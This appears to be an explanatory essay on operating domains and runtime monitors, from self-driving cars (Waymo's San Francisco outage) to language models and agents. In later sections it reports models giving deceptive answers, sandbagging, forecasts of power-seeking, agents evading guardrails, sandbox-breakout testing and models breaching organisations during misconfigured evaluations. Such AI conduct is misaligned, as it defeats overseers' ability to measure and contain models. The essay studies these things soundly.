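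| Monitor | Outside moments missed | False alarms | Untested share that remains | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0 | 5% | 5.95% |
| Misses 10%, false alarms 2% | 500 | 1,900 | 0.53% | 1.53% |
| Misses 1%, false alarms 20% | 50 | 19,000 | 0.07% | 1.07% |
| Misses 10% of known outside kinds and all others, false alarms 2% | 1,400 | 1,900 | 1.48% | 2.47% |

The last row shows what happens if a fifth of the moments outside the domain are of kinds that nobody used to test the monitor. The monitor misses all 1,000 of these and 400 of the other 4,000. The company would still report a miss rate of 10 per cent, because it measured that rate only on the kinds it had tested.

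The calculation assumes that false alarms do not change the error rate on the remaining cases inside the domain. It also leaves out the risk from the fallback, which matters most when the car uses the fallback often. The monitor in the third row would interrupt a fifth of permitted driving.

False alarms outnumber correct ones when a system rarely leaves its domain. If 0.1 per cent of 100,000 cases are outside the domain, a monitor that misses 10 per cent of them and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the rest will produce 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. Torfah and colleagues warn that people start to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms.

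False alarms do less harm when the fallback is better. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car with 15 learned controllers, each trained for different conditions. A monitor picks the one most likely to be safe in the current conditions, and switches to a slow, safe controller if none is likely enough to be safe. When the controllers together covered the conditions, the car met its requirement in up to 80 per cent of lane-keeping simulations and up to 70 per cent of those with pedestrians and other traffic. The monitor achieved these best results with false-alarm settings of up to 30 per cent. When the controllers did not cover all the conditions, choosing well among them was not enough, and every method violated the requirement in more than half of the simulations. Even then, the monitors did better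 when they could raise more false alarms.

### Learning about the outside from inside examples

An unfamiliarity monitor normally learns only from examples inside the domain, because its developers cannot collect examples of everything outside it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when this can work. They consider a set of possible situations, each pairing an inside distribution with an outside one. The learner chooses from a given class of classifiers. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best classifier in the class as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every situation in the set.

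If the set contains every possible situation, the task is not learnable for any class with more than one way of dividing inputs into inside and outside. The difficulty arises because inputs from inside and outside the domain can look the same. Suppose the domain requires 45 metres of visibility, and some images taken at 46 metres look identical to images taken at 44. The best decision about such an image depends on how often each visibility occurs in use, which cannot be learned from the training examples because they include none from outside the domain.

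Removing the overlap does not solve the problem in general. Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable under three further assumptions:

- for every input, some classifier in the class would mark it as outside;
- the class has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs it can divide in every possible way;
- there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier in the class can accept.

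Neural networks with continuous inputs generally satisfy these assumptions. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the inputs from outside the domain may lie in one of them.

The third assumption does not hold for digital images, because there are finitely many of them. But Fang and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the monitor only separates inside from outside, the class must then contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. There are 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible small greyscale images, so this exception does not help in practice.

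The theorems concern guarantees across many situations, so they do not show that a particular monitor will work badly. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many inside distributions are possible, the task is learnable exactly when each inside distribution has a single classifier that can be nearly the best both on the inside data and on every outside distribution that may accompany it. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

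Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the number of examples needed depend on the situation, and assume that every outside input is more than a distance τ from every inside one. A monitor that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an outside input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the examples fill the domain. If the inside inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

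Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such separation may explain why existing detectors do reasonably well on standard tests. But a learner cannot discover τ from examples inside the domain alone. Someone has to supply it, along with a distance measure that places dangerous inputs far from safe ones. Fog that gradually reduces visibility from 46 to 44 metres leaves no such gap.

### Conformal prediction

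With conformal prediction, a model returns a set of possible labels for each image, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". The developer can guarantee how often this set will contain the right label, even without knowing the distribution of the inputs.

The developer sets aside n labelled calibration images that played no part in training. Each gets a score that is high when the model gave the right label a low probability, for example one minus that probability. To be right with probability at least 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

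k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the limit, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, k is 950. If the 950th score is 0.8, the model returns every label to which it gives a probability of at least 0.2.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 calibration images and the new one is equally probable. Apart from ties, the new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950, and when it is, the set contains the right label.

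If the calibration images come from summer and the new one from a snowstorm, the images are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies. Even without such a change, the 95 per cent is only an average. If fog makes up 10 per cent of use, the prediction sets could contain the right label for every clear image but only half of the foggy ones and still meet the 95 per cent average.

A developer can use the same method to set an alarm, by scoring how unusual each image looks. Suppose the calibration set has 999 images, and the alarm goes off for any score above the 950th lowest. It will then go off for at most 5 per cent of new images that are exchangeable with the calibration set. Setting this limit on false alarms requires no images from outside the domain, but the limit doesn't cover misses, because an image from outside, such as a snowy one, may still receive a low score.

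### Monitoring without a declared domain

An engineer might conclude that a company does not need to declare a domain for a car with a good monitor. The car would drive wherever its inputs looked familiar and stop elsewhere, so nobody would have to list conditions such as snow, smoke or dirty lenses.

But the company could not then say how good the monitor was. To measure its misses, someone has to choose examples of inputs that it should reject. A monitor that rejects 99 per cent of snowy images may accept most images of smoke. Torfah and colleagues avoided listing inputs from outside the domain by hand, but they needed a requirement for the aircraft and a program that described its environment.

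A system can abstain by refusing every input that is not close to one on which it has been shown to work, which requires no description of the inputs outside its domain. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure does this. If a program that reads X-rays refuses an unfamiliar image, a radiologist can read it, as one would have done without the program. The refusal causes some delay, but the hospital does not need to know why the image was unusual.

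Refusing unfamiliar inputs works best where a refusal does little harm. Any test of whether an input is "close" to familiar ones assumes which differences matter, so a hospital using an image-reading program needs some evidence that the refusals catch the dangerous cases. The hospital also cannot tell from the supplier's tests how many of its own images the program will refuse. A car travelling at 60 km/h cannot decline to act, because even stopping has risks. The ability to refuse reduces how much a declared domain has to list, but a passenger still needs to know whether the car can complete the journey, and an authority needs to know where it may stop.

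### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions or in the middle of them with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gives its own account of the power cut in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

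Waymo had therefore planned for a single dark traffic light. Its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. A monitor that checked each junction separately could have classified every one correctly and still missed the important change, a rise in the number of cars needing help at the same time.

Waymo later told city supervisors that about 70 people at a time assist its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars. Assuming each request takes one minute, 70 people could answer 4,200 an hour, or about 1.7 per car. If requests came in faster than that, the queue would keep growing, so a fallback that works for one car may fail for a fleet.

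CBS News also reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Most pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reported cases of cars stopping in junctions to await instructions. Waymo's account includes the backlog but not the loss of contact, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the trouble. Either way, the fallback had its own operating conditions, including enough free staff and a working connection.

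Stopping was not always safe either. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The company paused its service at 6 p.m. and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in stages. It has since begun sending the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and has promised to revise its emergency procedures.

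California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission, which issue permits for driverless taxis, said they were looking into the incident. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the department was also drafting rules to ensure that remote drivers meet high standards of safety and responsiveness. Koopman argued in the same report that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could disable power, phone networks and roads at the same time, so testing each failure separately would not provide that proof.

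In July 2026, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The department could exclude freeways in a single order because a regulator can name a road type and a car can check for it on a map.

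## General-purpose models, which have no single operating domain

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single fixed intended use. The same model may summarise a patient's notes, correct a tax program and plan a holiday, and its developer offers it for all three without stating the conditions for any of them. A regulator can find every freeway on a map, but nobody has a comparable list of the situations in which a large language model will be used.

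### Khlaaf's argument

In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, which reappeared as a preprint in June 2026, Khlaaf observes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore where people will use it. She considers this approach hopeless for general models, because they have too many applications, each with its own risks. The same mistake can also do different harm depending on the use. An invented date may spoil a holiday plan, but in a medication record it could lead to a double dose.

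Khlaaf compares this with aviation. Authorities approve a particular aircraft design against its airworthiness requirements, and they have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She concludes that nobody should try to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task until someone can assess it for one. A company should choose a use, describe it and assess its risks, and should do this separately for each use it wants to offer.

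In the United States, an engine maker can obtain a type certificate for an engine alone, and several aircraft makers may then install it. The certificate comes with operating limits, such as maximum temperatures and speeds, and each aircraft maker has to show that its installation respects them. A language model used in many products is more like an engine than an aircraft, but its developer would need similar limits to certify it once for all of them, and nobody has yet found quantities for text that are equivalent to temperature and speed.

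Khlaaf also rejects the common practice of training a model to follow human values instead of assessing its risks. She classes those values as system requirements, which state what the makers want the system to do. A system can meet these requirements and still hurt someone. In her example, the system requirement is that a self-driving car move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing the lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 m/s². Engineers derive the safety requirement by studying the road and the people on it, so they can't write it until they know where the car will drive.

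### Five categories and one hospital

Khlaaf describes a use with five categories, which replace the roads and weather of a car's operating domain. The last column of the table below applies them to a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes.

| Category | What it covers | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 17 areas, including law, finance and human health | Discharge summaries for adult inpatients |
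| Users | People who run the system, supply or label its data, check it or are its subjects | The doctor who reads the summary and the patient whose notes it shortens |
| Vector | Points where a hazard can enter or spread, such as data, model, software and interface | Scanned letters among the notes, or a screen that hides the original text |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Patients who speak to staff through an interpreter |
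| Assets | Data, computing, staff, money and physical property | Confidential medical records |

The second category includes nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", such as correcting errors and bearing responsibility. Khlaaf separates these because a vague promise of human oversight leaves unclear what the person will do. For example, a doctor who signs fifty summaries in a shift may bear responsibility for them without correcting any.

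The assessors then go through combinations of the categories and write down each hazard they find. For the hospital, one hazard might be a summary that omits a penicillin allergy. The trigger is an allergy recorded only in a scanned letter in Portuguese. The vector is the input data, the protected characteristic is language, and the possible effect is a fatal reaction.

Each hazard also gets a risk index, which combines a severity number from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) with a likelihood letter from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In Khlaaf's template, a skin cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly is rated 2B (critical and probable). The team then keeps adding safeguards and recalculating the index until no unacceptable risk remains.

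Missing a fatal allergy rates a 1 for severity, but the hospital cannot choose the letter for likelihood from the list of categories. Khlaaf acknowledges that determining the likelihood of a hazard is beyond the scope of her paper and says it will require new techniques, from machine learning to social science, for each subject area. To estimate the likelihood, the hospital would need a representative sample of its own notes and someone to check the summaries. If checkers found two omissions in 1,000 summaries for patients with allergies, and the hospital discharged 10,000 such patients a year, it could expect about 20 omissions a year.

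Khlaaf's categories are better for finding hazards than for defining the boundary of an operating domain. Each of Shakeri's statements about a motorway car is true or false at a given moment, but a program can't use "human health" to decide whether to accept a particular file. The hospital would have to add limits that software can check, such as typed notes in English, patients over 18 and at most 50 pages. Khlaaf encourages users to refine the categories this way. Once they have done so for one hospital, the earlier methods for coverage and monitoring can be used, but the result applies only to that hospital's use.

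### Intended purpose in law

European law treats a general-purpose model separately from the products that use it. The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, their providers will have to assess the risks of that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance to suit the purpose.

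A product's purpose can change its legal status even when the model stays the same. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, which covers a program that ranks patients by urgency but may not cover one that only shortens notes. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

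The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, rather than by a single purpose. The developer must document the model, including the tasks it is for and the kinds of system that can use it. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them with adversarial inputs and reduce the systemic risks they find.

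OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer interprets these duties. It covers models with systemic risk under the EU Act and frontier models under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI (2026) also linked the framework to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when announcing it in May.

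This division of labour is sensible, since a developer cannot know the conditions in every hospital, and hospitals cannot test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. But if a doctor pastes notes into an ordinary chatbot, nobody may have tested the model on medical notes, even though the developer may have tested it for catastrophic risks.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices on the basis of their intended use. Its regulations define this as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, which the agency can infer from labels, advertising and other statements. A maker who seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one must show that both have the same intended use. For the riskiest devices, the application must also describe the disease and the patients the device is meant for, which gives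 reviewers a population in which to judge the error rate.

The patients the device is used on may still differ from that population. If a firm knows that doctors use its lawfully marketed device in some other way, the FDA does not treat that knowledge alone as a new intended use. Legally, a declared domain restricts the maker's claims more than it restricts how customers use the device.

### Testing what a model can do

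Some dangers don't depend on the mix of uses. A government worried about biological weapons wants to know whether a model could help a determined person build one. It learns little about this from how well the model does unrelated tasks, such as planning holidays, or from how often customers ask about weapons.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) organises its tests around this kind of danger and tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

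Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm and how. They choose tasks that such a person would have to complete, then try hard to get the model to succeed at them, which they call elicitation. They may improve the prompts, supply tools, allow many attempts or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that all the policies it compared included tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities. Developers typically run these tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

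Whereas an error rate is an average, a capability test looks for a maximum:

C = max P(success | s) over all s in S

Here S is the set of methods the testers try, and each method s may include repeated attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The model would therefore be dangerous if an attacker could recognise a success and keep trying, even though it fails too often to be useful as an assistant for this task.

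One success proves that a model can do a task, whatever other people use the model for. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports such a finding, and OpenAI could act on it without knowing what share of its customers were interested in hacking.

Failure is much weaker evidence, because relying on it means assuming that S contains methods as good as any that users will find. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi doubts that any team of testers can match what the internet will get out of a model after release. He accepts that the task involves extrapolation and wants developers to set their thresholds low enough to allow for it. A model may also underperform on purpose, which developers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research subject because its tests for this behavior are not yet mature.

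Capability tests also restore a small part of an operating domain, because a threat model names a user, a task and a harm, and the result holds for those. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes widening its tests as capabilities grow and usage changes, so the company does not treat the first list of threats as complete. Khlaaf objects to calling much of this work "red teaming". In cybersecurity the term means a staged attack that shows whether an organisation can detect and resist it, whereas AI developers usually mean a search for harmful outputs, which she would call boundary or stress testing.

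A high score on such a test is weak evidence of reliability. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, warns that there is often a gap between what AI systems demonstrate in tests and how dependably they work in real conditions. A model whose best summary of a patient's notes beats any doctor's may still leave out an allergy in one summary out of 500, an error rate that capability tests were not designed to measure.

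### Logged traffic as a profile

A developer with millions of users has a log of what people ask, a record of use that the makers of a new car lack. For everyday errors, a random sample of that log can serve as an operational profile, so the developer doesn't have to list the model's tasks first.

OpenAI used this approach when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It reported that, on a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive answers in 4.8 per cent of cases and GPT-5 with reasoning did so in 2.1 per cent. An answer counted as deceptive if, for example, the model claimed to have completed a task that it had not. In December 2025 OpenAI's researchers described a related method, production evaluations. The developer takes past conversations without identifying details, removes the last answer and has a new model write its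 own. The developer can then estimate, before release, how the model will behave. Real conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

These are error rates over a stated population, so they meet the statistical requirement that a list of benchmark questions usually fails to meet. They apply to future use only if future users ask what past users asked. A new model that can operate a computer will attract tasks that nobody gave the old one, so the log won't include them. Replaying conversations is also limited because each logged user reply responds to the old model, and the new model's answer might have led the user to write something different.

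The average over all traffic is also of little use to a particular customer. Suppose doctors use the model to summarise notes in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten such cases. Even if the model handles all ten correctly, its error rate on these summaries could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If hospitals' contracts keep their conversations out of the log, the sample contains no such cases. The developer can deliberately collect more medical conversations, but only after deciding that medical summaries are a use worth measuring separately.

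### Forecasting rare answers

Some behaviour is too rare to detect reliably in a sample of 100,000 answers. If graders find no instructions for making a chemical weapon in a sample of that size, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion requests could produce 30,000 such answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to close this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. They therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a specific text, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. For a broader type of behaviour, they can estimate p by asking the same query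 many times. Both methods provide information about queries that have not yet produced the behaviour.

Their forecast concerns the most dangerous query among n. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and look only at the ten or so highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line in this range. The team fits the line and extends it. In terms of the largest probability, this gives

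−ln p_max(n) ≈ A · n^(−b)

where A and b come from the fitted line. For illustration, suppose A is 128 and b is 0.301, so that −ln p_max halves whenever n grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln p_max | Chance that the worst query gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 10,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers. But the trend in those queries' probabilities of producing one would still indicate that a million queries are likely to include one with a substantial chance of doing so.

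Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind for several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power. They forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used for the fit. For misuse, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is crude by the standards of a braking system, but useful to a developer who has to decide whether a danger will appear soon or not at all.

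The method works without a list of uses, but the queries must come from one population, because the line describes the tail of a particular distribution. If someone posts a prompt online that defeats the model's safeguards, thousands of people may copy it, which changes the distribution, and the old line no longer applies. Testers also have to name the behaviour in advance. They can't use a forecast about chemical weapons to predict summaries that omit allergies; someone must first make "omits an allergy" a target and be able to recognise it in an answer.

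### Agents with a smaller world

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a database or a payment system, and so can act as well as write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 per cent. Tools add to the danger, but engineers can restrict them. A company can list the five actions its booking agent is able to take, even though it cannot list everything a customer might type.

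Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose building an operating domain around the agent in this way. In their example, a language model plans the work of a service robot. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the people there, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. Three separate layers check the plan:

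- The user layer compares it with the instruction, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes its surroundings. A plan that leaves out the water fails here.
- The operational layer compares the current state of the building with the certified domain. If room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, it blocks that visit. If the corridor to room 12 is dim, it lowers the speed limit.
- The functional layer watches the robot's movements as it carries out the plan.

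Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single filter could do all this, because the information arrives at different times. For example, checking the caregiver's words cannot show that a corridor is dark.

The domain is a subset of the possible states of the world. It covers the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the time and occupancy, who has authority, and social limits such as privacy. Within the domain, the operational layer also sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how long it may work before the next checkpoint. An agent that prepares discharge summaries might be allowed to read one patient's record and save a draft, then have to stop until a doctor approves it.

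Each layer has a contract that guarantees a result with some probability if an assumption holds, and that result is the next layer's assumption. If each of the three layers has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them hold is at least 97 per cent, even if their failures are related, so up to 300 in 10,000 tasks could go wrong. Each 1 per cent figure must be estimated from some population of tasks, which Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem because each step of an agent's work depends on the last and conditions drift after deployment. Their position paper sketches a design and offers a structure for the argument, but it gives no evidence yet that an agent would be safe.

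*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a simpler kind of restriction, symbolic guardrails, which are ordinary code that checks an agent's action against an explicit rule. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer. The usual alternatives are to put the rule in the prompt and rely on the model to obey it, or to have a second model judge the first.

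A review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents found that the designers of 49 had stated no rules and expected the agent to use common sense. Another 19 had only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a set of checkable rules for the agent as a whole, while 5 of the 25 for agents with a limited job did. This is only a count of what researchers have written, so it doesn't prove that checkable rules are impossible for general agents. But it fits the argument for operating domains well, since the only benchmarks with such rules were those where someone had fixed the agent's tasks and tools.

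The team then examined the rules for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74 per cent, and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks. The enforceable share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57 rules. The medical rules came from language models and an automated hazard analysis, so a real hospital might write different ones.

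Finally, they ran agents with and without the guardrails. Both versions had the full rules in their prompts.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
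| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the code rejects every action that would break one. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because each rejection comes with an explanation, so the agent can try something else when it would otherwise have finished with a wrong result. The gains for the airline agents are too small to rule out chance, and the gain for GPT-5 is a single task. Without guardrails, the medical agent broke a rule in 62 per cent of 50 tasks in which simulated users tried to trick it.

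In a summary, a hospital would worry most about the rules that code could not enforce, such as making nothing up, following a procedure in order, using an appropriate tone and interpreting vague instructions sensibly. A guardrail can stop the agent from opening another patient's record but cannot check whether its summary of the right record is complete. Engineers can sometimes rewrite a vague rule as a strict one. For example, the airline could block all compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but then it would refuse someone who asks for their money back.

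In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report a much less encouraging result from a study on an earlier version of the airline benchmark's family. Blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a different measure from that of Hong and colleagues, who counted only violations that their code could detect and recorded task completion separately. The survey's figure also comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. For now, a company can expect guardrails to prevent particular actions but should measure how many tasks are completed safely and correctly.

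Writing the rules is also hard to automate. On one benchmark in the survey, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the meaning. A hospital that has a model turn its policies into code would therefore need people to check each rule.

A restriction protects people only if it is actually in place. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in which the actual setting differed from the one the testers had assumed.

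### OpenAI's safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case covers a system in a given context. For a general-purpose model, that context is difficult to define.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making safety cases as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power is a challenge because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

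OpenAI's reason differs from Khlaaf's. She attributes the difficulty to the number of uses, which a company can reduce by choosing a single use. OpenAI worries that a new model may behave in ways the last one did not, which could happen even in a narrow setting. An aircraft maker can reuse much of what it knows about the previous wing, but evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI can also state the conditions most easily during training, because it owns the computers and decides what they connect to. The guidelines call for repeated attempts to break out of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs), records that nobody can alter, and a monitor that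 can pause a run automatically.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the training environment. This gives the training run something close to an operating domain, with a boundary that engineers can describe and attack. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. By the last stage, the model may be working on a customer's computer with files that OpenAI has never seen.
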